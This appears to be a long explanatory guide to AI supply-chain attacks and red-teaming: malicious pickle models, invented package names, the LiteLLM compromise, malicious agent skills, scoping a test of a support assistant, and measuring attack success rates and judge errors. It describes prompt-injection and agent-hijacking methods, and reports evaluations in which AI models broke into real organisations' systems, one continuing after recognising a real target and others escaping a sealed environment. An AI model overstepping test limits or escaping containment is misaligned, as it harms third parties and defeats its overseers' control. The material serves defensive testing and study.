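Hugging Face checks uploads with three model scanners and two antivirus services, according to *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026). A static scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they call with a list of forbidden or approved ones. A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and records what it does. Dynamic scanning takes more computing power and can miss code that stays inactive during the test.

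In January 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company that sells its own scanner, reported two malicious models on Hugging Face. Loading either one would have given someone at a fixed internet address control of the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, hadn't flagged them, probably because they used an unusual compression format. That format also kept PyTorch's standard loader from opening them.

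The pickle data in both files also broke off soon after the malicious instructions. To test the effect, the researchers made a harmless pickle file that wrote some text to disk, then damaged a copy near its end. Picklescan warned about the intact file but reported only an error for the damaged one. Python also stopped with an error when loading the damaged file, but only after writing the text, because it carries out each instruction as it reads it.

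Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle damaged files. The models didn't imitate any popular project and looked like trials of the method. ReversingLabs names no victims.

A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because so many Python packages can run code. Pradhan and colleagues also got around lists of approved functions by replacing the code behind an approved name. Their attack had a 63% evasion rate across scanners and got past PyTorch's restricted loader. The result comes from a preprint in which the researchers tested their own attack.

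Malicious models nevertheless seem to be rare. Pradhan and colleagues cite a search of about 760,000 Hugging Face models that found 91 malicious ones, or about 0.01%. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, or about 1.3%. The two searches used different methods, but the hundredfold difference in rates suggests that most flagged models aren't malware. A tester should therefore find out what a flagged file does before reporting it as an attack.

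A safe weight format doesn't protect users when the malicious code is in another file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attacker copied the original description almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. The script printed fake training progress, then fetched commands from a public text-sharing site. On Windows, these commands installed a program that stole passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The attacker could change the commands without touching the repository, so a scan of the repository alone couldn't have found that program.

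The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had seemingly auto-generated names that followed one of two patterns. The download count therefore doesn't show how many people ran the script.

### Package names that models invent

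Programmers install most Python packages from a public registry called PyPI and most JavaScript packages from another called npm. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can register the name of one of these packages, upload malware under it and wait for a programmer to follow the model's advice. Security researchers call this "slopsquatting".

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models popular questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and tasks that another model had written from descriptions of real packages. They collected package names from the install commands in the answers. They also asked each model which packages its code needed and, separately, which packages the task needed. Then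 they checked every name against lists from the two registries.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) didn't exist. Install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so most names probably came from the follow-up questions. The rates don't show how often a programmer would have installed an invented package.

The attack depends on a model inventing the same package name again. The researchers picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can find the persistent names by asking common questions repeatedly. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so a check for misspellings would miss most of them.

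Checking that a package exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered its name. Fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on valid answers reduced its rate of invented package names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming problems it solved on a standard test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. The figures below come from the November version of his preprint, which corrects earlier versions that counted some valid import statements as inventions.

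| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 5 |
| Code samples | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share of package names | 5.2% for commercial models, 21.7% for open ones | 3.6–5.0%, depending on the model |
| Language with the higher rate | JavaScript | Python |
| Overlap between models | 81% of invented names came from only one model | All five models invented the same 104 names |

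The one open model in Churilov's test, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the commercial ones. Smaller models may do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found package hallucination rates from 16.1% to 47.9% across eight models. The counting method also matters, since wrongly treating modules that come with Python as invented packages would have raised the study's average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

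Attackers don't yet seem to be registering these names in large numbers. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, while others may have come from researchers or defenders. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. He estimates that an attacker could collect invented names on this scale for about $1,160.

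People or automated systems do install packages whose names models have invented. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had repeatedly invented, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months.

### LiteLLM

A correct package name doesn't protect users if an attacker can publish under it. In March 2026 this happened to LiteLLM, a Python package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface and often holds the access keys for all of them. *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon*, from the security vendor Integrity360, reports that LiteLLM has over 95 million downloads a month and lists several agent frameworks that depend on it.

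LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* give the maintainers' account:

1. LiteLLM's automated build process ran Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying an exact version. After attackers compromised Trivy, the build process ran a malicious copy.
2. The scanner could read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, although it had no need for them.
3. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's own release process.
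4. The new versions searched a computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's.

LiteLLM describes the route through Trivy as its present understanding, not an established fact. Cline's automated jobs had a similar weakness.

Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran every time Python started, as Coopersmith (2026) reported in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*. Installing the package was enough to expose a computer, even if no program on it used LiteLLM.

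LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes, but the maintainers told anyone who had installed the package within a window of more than five hours to check their systems. Some of those people had LiteLLM only because another package had installed it. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe because it fixed the exact versions of the packages it depended on. The attackers hadn't changed the public source code, so a tester who reviewed only that code would have found nothing wrong.

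### Malicious skills for agents

A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent can follow to do a particular task. Users of OpenClaw, the open-source agent involved in the Cline incident, can download skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a skill has the same authority as the agent itself. A malicious skill can therefore use the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts.

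The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and counted 341 as malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). These had professional-looking documentation that listed "prerequisites" and told the user to install a helper program. The program was malware that stole passwords and other data. On Windows it came in a password-protected archive, which automated antivirus scanners can't open. The attack could work without manipulating the model, because a person could follow the instructions.

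The remaining six worked differently. Two skills for searching a prediction market had a backdoor inside a search function that otherwise appeared to work, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share of the total had fallen from about 12% to less than 8%.

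Other companies' counts differ widely. Snyk's *ToxicSkills* confirmed malicious instructions in 76 of 3,984 skills, or 1.9%, although 13.4% had at least one critical security issue. Unit 42 cites Bitdefender's estimate of about 17%. The companies examined the marketplace at different times and may have counted different things, and all of them sell security products. The counts show that ClawHub carried malware, but not how likely a typical user was to install it.

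A tester should read a skill's instructions as well as its code, and follow any download to its source. The tester can then run the skill on an isolated machine with fake credentials and see whether it tries to send them anywhere.

### Exposed model servers and experiment trackers

A model server runs a model and answers requests over a network. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow, records training runs and often stores the finished models. Developers often set these up for a trusted internal network, sometimes without a login. If a company accidentally exposes one to the internet, a stranger may be able to use its processors or download the company's fine-tuned model. A stranger who can also write to the tracker could replace a stored model with a malicious pickle file. The next machine to load that file without restrictions would run the attacker's code.

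Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machines, had a flaw that a malicious model registry could exploit (CVE-2024-37032). Ollama downloads a model in parts and names each part by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents. Versions before 0.1.34 didn't check the digest's format, so a registry could send a file path instead and make Ollama write outside its own folder. The security company Wiz, which found the flaw, showed that this could let an attacker run code on the server. Ollama didn't require a login by default, so an attacker who could reach a server could tell it to download a model from their own registry.

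Web testers have long known this kind of mistake as path traversal. It doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so a tester who only sends prompts to the support assistant would never find it. The tester also needs to look for model servers and trackers that outsiders can reach, and check their versions and logins.

### What an inventory and a signature can show

A bill of materials lists a product's components. An AI bill of materials lists models, adapters and datasets as well as software packages. It can record each component's supplier, version, licence and digest, and the data and methods used to train each model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software inventories, have fields for this information.

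After the LiteLLM compromise, a company with an accurate inventory could have quickly found which of its systems contained version 1.82.7 or 1.82.8, including systems where another package had installed it. But an inventory is only as complete as the information suppliers disclose, and it can become wrong without the company changing anything. During his tests, Churilov requested a DeepSeek model by a general name that was supposed to mean V3.2, but data returned with responses from the same period identified the model as V4 Flash.

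Signing protects a file against later changes. The publisher calculates the file's digest and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that exact file. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the attack. It recommends taking the public key from a fixed point in the code's history, so that an attacker can't substitute a different key later.

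If LiteLLM had signed its PyPI packages with a private key the attackers couldn't reach, the malicious versions would have failed the check for users who verified signatures. But the attackers could have stolen a key kept with the publishing credentials and signed the malware themselves.

Neither an inventory nor a signature can show that a model is free of backdoors. Suppose a developer unknowingly trains a model on web pages that include a few hundred poisoned documents, and these plant a backdoor in the weights. The developer can then list the dataset accurately and sign the weights with a valid signature, and the model will still contain the backdoor.

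Investigators can compare an ordinary software package with its source code, as LiteLLM did for its earlier releases, and find anything an attacker has added. Model weights have no readable source to compare them with. Retraining the model from the listed data would be expensive and could plant the same backdoor.

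## How is a test run, from permission to report?

A test starts with written permission and ends with a retest of whatever the company has fixed. In between, the testers agree on limits with the company, work out how the system fits together, attack it, and report what an attacker could achieve. Suppose the kettle company hires an outside firm to run such a test on its support assistant in three weeks.

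### Whose permission do the testers need?

The company can permit attacks only on what it controls. It owns the assistant's instructions, its documents and the code that joins the parts. But it may rent computers from a cloud provider, while a model developer hosts the model and another firm runs the server that connects the assistant to the payment system.

Cloud providers generally publish standing rules for customers who want to test their own rented machines. These rules typically forbid flooding the machines with traffic or touching other customers' systems. The model developer's terms may forbid attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, so the company should ask the developer for written permission. Otherwise the developer may suspend the account mid-test, which would also shut down the live assistant if it uses the same account.

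If the firm that runs the payment server hasn't consented to the test, the testers can replace its server with a dummy that records payment requests and moves no money.

The written authorisation names the testers, the systems, the dates, and the accounts and internet addresses the testers will use. It also gives a 24-hour phone number for each side. Whoever signs it needs authority over every system it names. For example, a support manager may want the assistant tested but have no authority to let testers into the customer database.

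### The law on testing without permission

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Victims can also sue in some cases. In 2022, the Justice Department instructed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research into security flaws. That policy doesn't prevent a lawsuit, and it may not protect a researcher who gets a chatbot to write hate speech, because that is not obviously a security flaw.

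In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorised. The attempt needn't damage anything. An email written to make the support assistant disclose another customer's record seems to fit this wording. Consent counts only if it comes from someone entitled to control the access, which is another reason to check who signs the authorisation. As originally passed, the Act had no defence for research in the public interest.

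Some companies publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues called for extending this protection to people who test AI in good faith, and for rules of engagement and standard forms for reporting flaws. A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so a model developer's promise wouldn't protect a researcher who sent test emails to the kettle company.

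Terms differ between companies and can change, so a researcher should keep a dated copy. They should also check whether the promise covers manipulating a model's answers as well as breaking into software, and whether the company may still close their account.

### Setting the scope and the threat model

The rules of engagement set out in writing what testers may attack, how, when, and when they must stop. Here they cover the support mailbox, the website chat window, the document store, the assistant's memory, and its refund and mail tools. They exclude the payment firm's server and the staff's own email accounts.

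*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions to settle before a test, including which version of the model the testers will attack, which safeguards are already in place, and how much risk the company would accept. A test of last month's model with its filters switched off would reveal little about the assistant that customers use today.

The testers also need a threat model. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft break each attack into five parts, and the table applies this scheme to two of their case studies and to the support assistant.

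| Part | Video application | Image generator | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | A generative AI service that processes videos | A model that makes pictures from text | The assistant, its documents and its tools |
| Actor | A hostile user | An ordinary user | A customer who wants money he isn't owed |
| Method | Upload a specially made video file | Ask for pictures of people without stating their gender | Send an email containing instructions |
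| Weakness | An outdated video component | Bias in the model | The model may obey the email, and the payment service trusts the model |
| Impact | Access to internal systems | Pictures that reinforce stereotypes | Lost money |

The weakness in the video application was an old kind of software flaw. A stranger's file could make the server send requests into the company's internal network. The product's developers updated the component and moved it to an isolated environment where it couldn't reach the network.

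The image generator's case involved no attacker. The testers sent each prompt, such as one about a secretary and a boss, 50 times because a single picture of a male boss would not have proved bias. They then labelled the genders of the people in the pictures by hand.

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. One lesson was to try simple methods first, because handwritten prompts often worked as well as gradient-based attacks or better, and real attackers are more likely to use them. The team also matches its methods to the model. For example, it considers it a waste of time to hide instructions in an elaborate code if the target is a small model that can't decode them.

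Testers need human experts for some judgements. A second model can reliably recognise hate speech, but the team found models less reliable at judging answers about medicine or cybersecurity. The team also tests what happens to ordinary users, because harmful content that appears by accident is probably worse than the same content extracted by someone trying hard to get it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect any system to become completely secure. They aim to use repeated rounds of testing and fixing to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Since a model can repeat anything in its input, the support assistant's threat model should include every record that the code might load, even if the model has never revealed one.

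### Keeping the test inside its limits

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations during security tests. All the tests involved Irregular, a company that builds environments for measuring how well models can hack. OpenAI's models were involved in a similar incident at Irregular.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. In each test, Anthropic asked a Claude model to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's instructions also set no limits on where Claude could search.

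Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems, belonging to three organisations:

- In four runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude took credentials from the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its live data.
- In one run, Claude published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
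- In one run, Claude couldn't reach its fictional target and broke into another company's application instead.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. In one case, the fictional target again had a real company's name. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular traced Meta's and Anthropic's incidents to the same fault in its environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stressed the models hadn't escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

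Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company found it only in July, in a review it began because OpenAI had disclosed a different breach. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything either.

The companies disagree about how far to blame the models. Google said that Gemini stopped in all three cases and that its behaviour wasn't a sign of misalignment, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google also said it had no need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' biased reasoning and their willingness to do harm to finish a narrow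 task.

Whichever explanation is right, a model that stops after entering a third party's system has stopped too late. Claude Opus 4.7 continued even after identifying its target as real. Claude Mythos 5 inferred that it might be on the real internet but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck concludes that the infrastructure has to enforce the limits because a model's own judgement can't.

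Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems. Anthropic paused its security tests, moved the riskiest internal ones to stronger isolation, and built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. It now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

- Block internet access by default, except to the model itself, and check the block before every evaluation.
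- Confirm that the task has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way to finish.
- List the permitted targets and actions in the model's instructions. Word the limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during each run, and end the run if the model leaves the agreed scope.

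Blocking the network may not be enough for the most capable models. In the breach that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed environment and reach Hugging Face. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to let a model try to escape before the real evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. Anthropic says its own pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted scope.

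The support assistant can send emails and make payments, and the testers may use more capable agents to attack it. So they work on a copy of the assistant with invented customers, the dummy payment server, and a mail server that delivers only to their own mailbox. Before each day's testing, they try to reach an outside address they own and confirm that the attempt fails. The rules identify each target by its exact address, since a company name could lead an agent to the wrong company.

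The rules also state when everyone must stop:

- A real customer's data appears.
- A system outside the agreed list responds.
- Real money moves, or an email leaves the test environment.
- The cost of calls to the model passes a set limit.

The testers then phone the company, save the logs and wait for written permission to continue. An automatic control should cut off any agents they are using, because an agent can do a lot of damage before the testers reach anyone by phone.

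### Mapping the system and attacking it

The testers spend the first few days sending the assistant ordinary requests and reading its logs. They note which documents the code fetches, which tools the model calls and whose permissions those tools use. They compare this with the company's design documents, which may be out of date. If they find a tool in the logs that nobody had mentioned, such as one for changing delivery addresses, they ask the company to add it to the scope in writing before they use it.

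Next, testers work backwards from each damaging result, such as a refund the customer isn't owed. They try plain requests first and change one thing at a time, so they can tell which change made the difference. They also reset the assistant's memory after every run, because a note saved during one attempt could affect the next.

For each run, testers save the model's version and settings, its full input, every tool call and the result. The developer may replace the model before the company has read the report, and without these records nobody could tell whether an attack that later failed had been stopped by a fix.

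Testers should demonstrate only as much as they need to establish the harm. To prove that the assistant discloses other people's records, they get it to disclose an invented customer's record. They count a refund attack as successful only when the dummy server accepts a payment request. A message from the assistant confirming the payment isn't enough, because models can generate confirmations of actions they haven't taken. If the testers find a flaw that a criminal could exploit immediately in the live assistant, they phone the company that day.

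### What a finding looks like

Suppose the testers send the same email 50 times, asking for a refund on an order that doesn't qualify for one. Seven runs end in a payment. The finding might look like this:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A customer's email can make the assistant pay a refund that isn't owed |
| Preconditions | The attacker needs an email account and the number of an order he has placed. He doesn't need a password or inside knowledge. |
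| System tested | Test copy of the assistant, with the model version, instructions and settings listed |
| Evidence | The dummy payment server accepted unearned refunds in 7 of 50 runs. Logs of all 50 runs are attached. |
| Cause | The model follows instructions in the email, and the payment service accepts any refund of up to $200 that the assistant requests. |
| Business impact | Repeated losses of up to $200 each, which the logs record as normal refunds |
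| Fix | The payment service checks the order record itself and pays only if the order qualifies and has had no earlier refund. It sends all other requests to staff. |
| Retest | Due two weeks after the company makes the change |

Seven successes in 50 runs is a rate of 14%, though so few runs leave a good deal of uncertainty about the true rate. If every success paid $200, the average loss per email would be:

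0.14 × $200 = $28

A thousand such emails would cost the company about $28,000 if the attacker had enough orders, nobody in the finance department noticed, and nothing else stopped the emails.

The 43 failures also belong in the evidence. If the model had refused in all of them, the company would be relying entirely on the model. If the payment service had blocked some, the developers would know that its existing checks were partly responsible and where to strengthen them.

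After the company changes the payment service, the testers repeat the original 50 runs and add 50 with reworded emails. Suppose the model still requests an unearned refund in 12 of the 100 runs, but the payment service rejects every such request. The testers also send 20 genuine claims to check that the fix doesn't block legitimate refunds, and all 20 are paid. Because the new check is ordinary code, the testers can also test it by sending unearned refund requests straight to the payment service, without waiting for the model to produce them.

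The company can now close the finding about refunds. The report should still record that the model follows the instructions in some of these emails, because the company may later give the assistant another tool without this check.

The report also lists what the testers didn't test. They didn't attack the payment firm's server, for example, and a reader who sees only the findings might assume they had tested it and found it secure.

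### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer and colleagues used the phrase "security theater" for measures that reassure people more than they protect them. They examined six published cases of AI red teaming, mostly by the companies that built the models, and reviewed the wider research. The aims were often vague, and no standard governed what testers had to disclose. Only three of the six cases included specific examples of harmful behaviour. In one case, some testers with limited time kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce, so harder attacks may have gone untested.

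Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do effective work in private. They object to presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk when nobody outside can tell what a team tried. A clear threat model and scope answer much of this objection. Anyone who reads the refund finding knows which attacker the testers imitated, what counted as success, how often the attack worked and which version they attacked. Somebody else could repeat the test and might get a different result. If a company announces only that experts have red-teamed its assistant, outsiders don't have the details they need to repeat the test.

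Majumdar and colleagues criticise testers for focusing on the model and neglecting the software and people around it. They think AI red teaming has lost touch with decades of cybersecurity practice, in which testers follow each flaw until someone has fixed it and checked the fix. The stages of the support assistant's test come from that practice. But the researchers admit that cybersecurity methods may not transfer fully to systems that behave unpredictably.

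They also want red teams to start before anyone has built the system. At that stage, a red team could ask whether the assistant needs to pay refunds at all. By the time the kettle company hires its testers, the assistant is already serving customers, and a three-week test leaves little time for that question.

A clear scope does less to relieve pressure inside the company. *Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software. One said that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the red team should let the defenders win. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and companies outside China may behave differently, but the incentive to avoid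 expensive findings just before a launch exists elsewhere too.

A company can even use a precise scope to avoid learning much. One interviewee tested a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. The list made his task clear but gave him no reason to look for stolen data or misused tools.

Some contract terms can make such avoidance harder. The testers can insist on sending their report to someone senior to the manager responsible for the launch. The company can agree to record every decision on a finding, including any decision to accept the risk, and who made it. It can also pay for the retest in advance, so that nobody has to ask for more money after the assistant goes live. The company still decides what to fix. Even at Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them.

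## How do you measure an attack that works only some of the time?

A tester runs the attack many times and reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a goal defined in advance. In the test of the support assistant, the refund email worked in 7 of 50 runs, a rate of 14%. Before relying on that figure, the company needs to know how far the true rate could be from 14% and what the testers counted as an attempt and a success.

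### Why the same email fails and then succeeds

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the application's code usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If, after the refund email, the token that begins a refund request has a probability of 14% and the tokens that begin a refusal share the other 86%, the code will start a refund request about one time in seven. Every later token depends on that choice, so a single random pick can determine the outcome of the run.

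A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At a temperature of zero, the code always picks the most likely token. Even then, a hosted model's answers can vary, because the provider's machines may round numbers differently between runs. The input can also change, for example if someone adds a document to the retrieval store.

### What the number depends on

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined an earlier comparison of two jailbreaking methods on the same model. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first method had 392 chances at each harmful request and effectively succeeded if any one response complied, while the second had a single chance. With 392 chances, even a response that complies 1% of the time is almost certain to turn up:

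1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98

The researchers then sent 160 undisguised requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got at least one compliant response to 83% of them. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of a jailbreak's apparent effectiveness may come from repeated attempts.

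The goal matters as much as the number of attempts. Some of those 160 "harmful" requests asked for things such as tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the category for political activities, Chouldechova and her colleagues found only one where an answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence of a safety problem. In the refund test, "the assistant promises a refund" would be an easier goal than "the payment server accepts one", so it would give a higher success rate.

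The rate also depends on what the attacker knows. A tester who has read the assistant's system prompt and can watch its tool calls will find a working email sooner than a customer who sees only the replies. The rate applies only to one version of the model, with one system prompt and one set of filters. A usable statement of the refund result would therefore be that one email, written by testers who had read the system prompt, produced an accepted payment in 7 of 50 single attempts against a named model version with empty memory.

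### What 50 or 100 runs can show

**Seven successes in 50 runs.** If the testers repeated the whole exercise, they might get 4 successes or 11. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas when successes are few, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.14), n is the number of runs (50), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives

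(0.178 ± 0.104) / 1.077, or about 7% to 26%.

At $200 per success, the expected loss per email is therefore between about $14 and $52. If the company reworded its system prompt and the email then worked in 3 of 50 runs, the interval would be about 2% to 16%. The two intervals overlap so much that the testers couldn't tell whether the new wording had helped.

**A 2% chance per attempt.** An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt has a 2% chance, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts is

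1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

**No success in 100 runs.** When the testers repeated the refund attack after the fix, none of the 100 runs ended in a payment. This doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The highest rate that still fits the result at 95% confidence is the one at which 100 straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

A shortcut for this calculation is dividing 3 by the number of runs. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 runs without a success. For the refund fix, their direct tests of the payment service are better evidence than the count of runs. If the company had only told the model to be more careful, the testers would have little evidence besides that count.

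All three calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Suppose instead that one email in 50 always works and the other 49 never do. The average success rate is still 2%, but an attacker who picks one email at random and sends it 50 times has only a 2% chance of success, not the 64% the formula gives. An attacker who sends each of the 50 emails once is certain to succeed.

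Attempts also aren't independent when one affects the next, which is why the testers reset the assistant's memory after every run. In a real attack, the company may block the sender after the fifth email. An attacker who can see the replies will learn from them, so later attempts may succeed more often than early ones. Testers should also vary the wording, because 50 runs of one email measure only how often that email works.

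Chouldechova and her colleagues saw the effect of unequal chances in their data. As they raised the temperature, the average chance of success per attempt stayed at around 20% except at the highest settings, while the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts kept growing. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never worked gained a small chance of working, so more of them succeeded at least once over repeated attempts.

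### The agent-hijacking evaluation

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how much the success rate changes with the attack used and the number of attempts. The experiment, described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task for its user comes across data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

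The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The institute's staff first spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding more serious goals for the attacker, such as running a program from an untrusted address or emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

The strongest attack that came with the framework succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks specifically for this model. They used a random subset of the workspace tasks for development and the rest for measurement, so the attacks couldn't succeed merely by fitting the examples. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the testers hadn't used for development. The 11% result alone would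 have made the agent look far safer than it was against an attacker who adapts.

The institute also examined five attacker tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for each task differed widely. Large-scale data theft seldom worked but would do great damage, while running a malicious script often worked and could enable further attacks. An average hides these differences, so a report should give a rate for each goal.

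When the testers made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, the average would have risen to almost 100%, because the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder than others, and a tester who used 57% in the formula for repeated attempts would have badly overestimated the risk in those.

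These rates are of little use for judging newer models. CAISI later found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US ones, for example to send phishing emails or hand over login credentials. It also helped design the analysis of Gray Swan's second competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such competitions because models grow resistant to a fixed set of attacks, while people keep inventing new ones.

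### When the judge is wrong

For some goals, ordinary code can check whether the attack succeeded. In the refund test, it can check whether the dummy server accepted a payment. Other goals require someone to read the reply, for example to decide whether it indirectly disclosed a customer's illness. When there are thousands of replies, testers usually give this job to a second model, called a judge.

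Chouldechova and her colleagues show how a judge's mistakes distort the rate:

measured rate = (real successes caught × true rate) + (failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose an attack really works 2% of the time, and the judge catches 95% of successes but also flags 5% of failures. The measured rate is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068, or 6.8%.

That is more than three times the true rate, and 72% of the "successes" are false alarms. The judge's mistakes can also make two equally safe systems look different. In one example from the research, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of mistakes on each system.

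*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured such mistakes against 6,642 human labels of replies from four openly available models under five kinds of attack. A first judge had flagged all the replies as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%, by the paper's counts (its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The researchers then gave four other judges equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. They also often agreed with one another when they were wrong, so a majority vote among judges can't replace human checks.

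The study left out plain refusals, which make up most replies and are easy to judge, so judges would be right more often on a complete set. But a success rate counts only flagged replies, which are the ones the researchers examined. False flags distorted the results most for Best-of-N, an attack that resends a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes to its letters, because a single false flag in all those tries counts as a success. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack, but after the researchers corrected for false flags it was the weakest.

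Judges can also miss real successes. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human votes on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful replies, though about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three general-purpose models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%, so the same replies would have produced very different success rates depending on the judge. Adding a one-sentence refusal to the start of an otherwise unchanged harmful reply often reversed these models' verdicts.

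A tester who uses a judge should therefore have people label a random sample of its decisions, including replies it didn't flag, and publish the error rates with the result. Since the judge's mistakes vary by target and attack, the tester needs a separate sample for each combination they want to compare.

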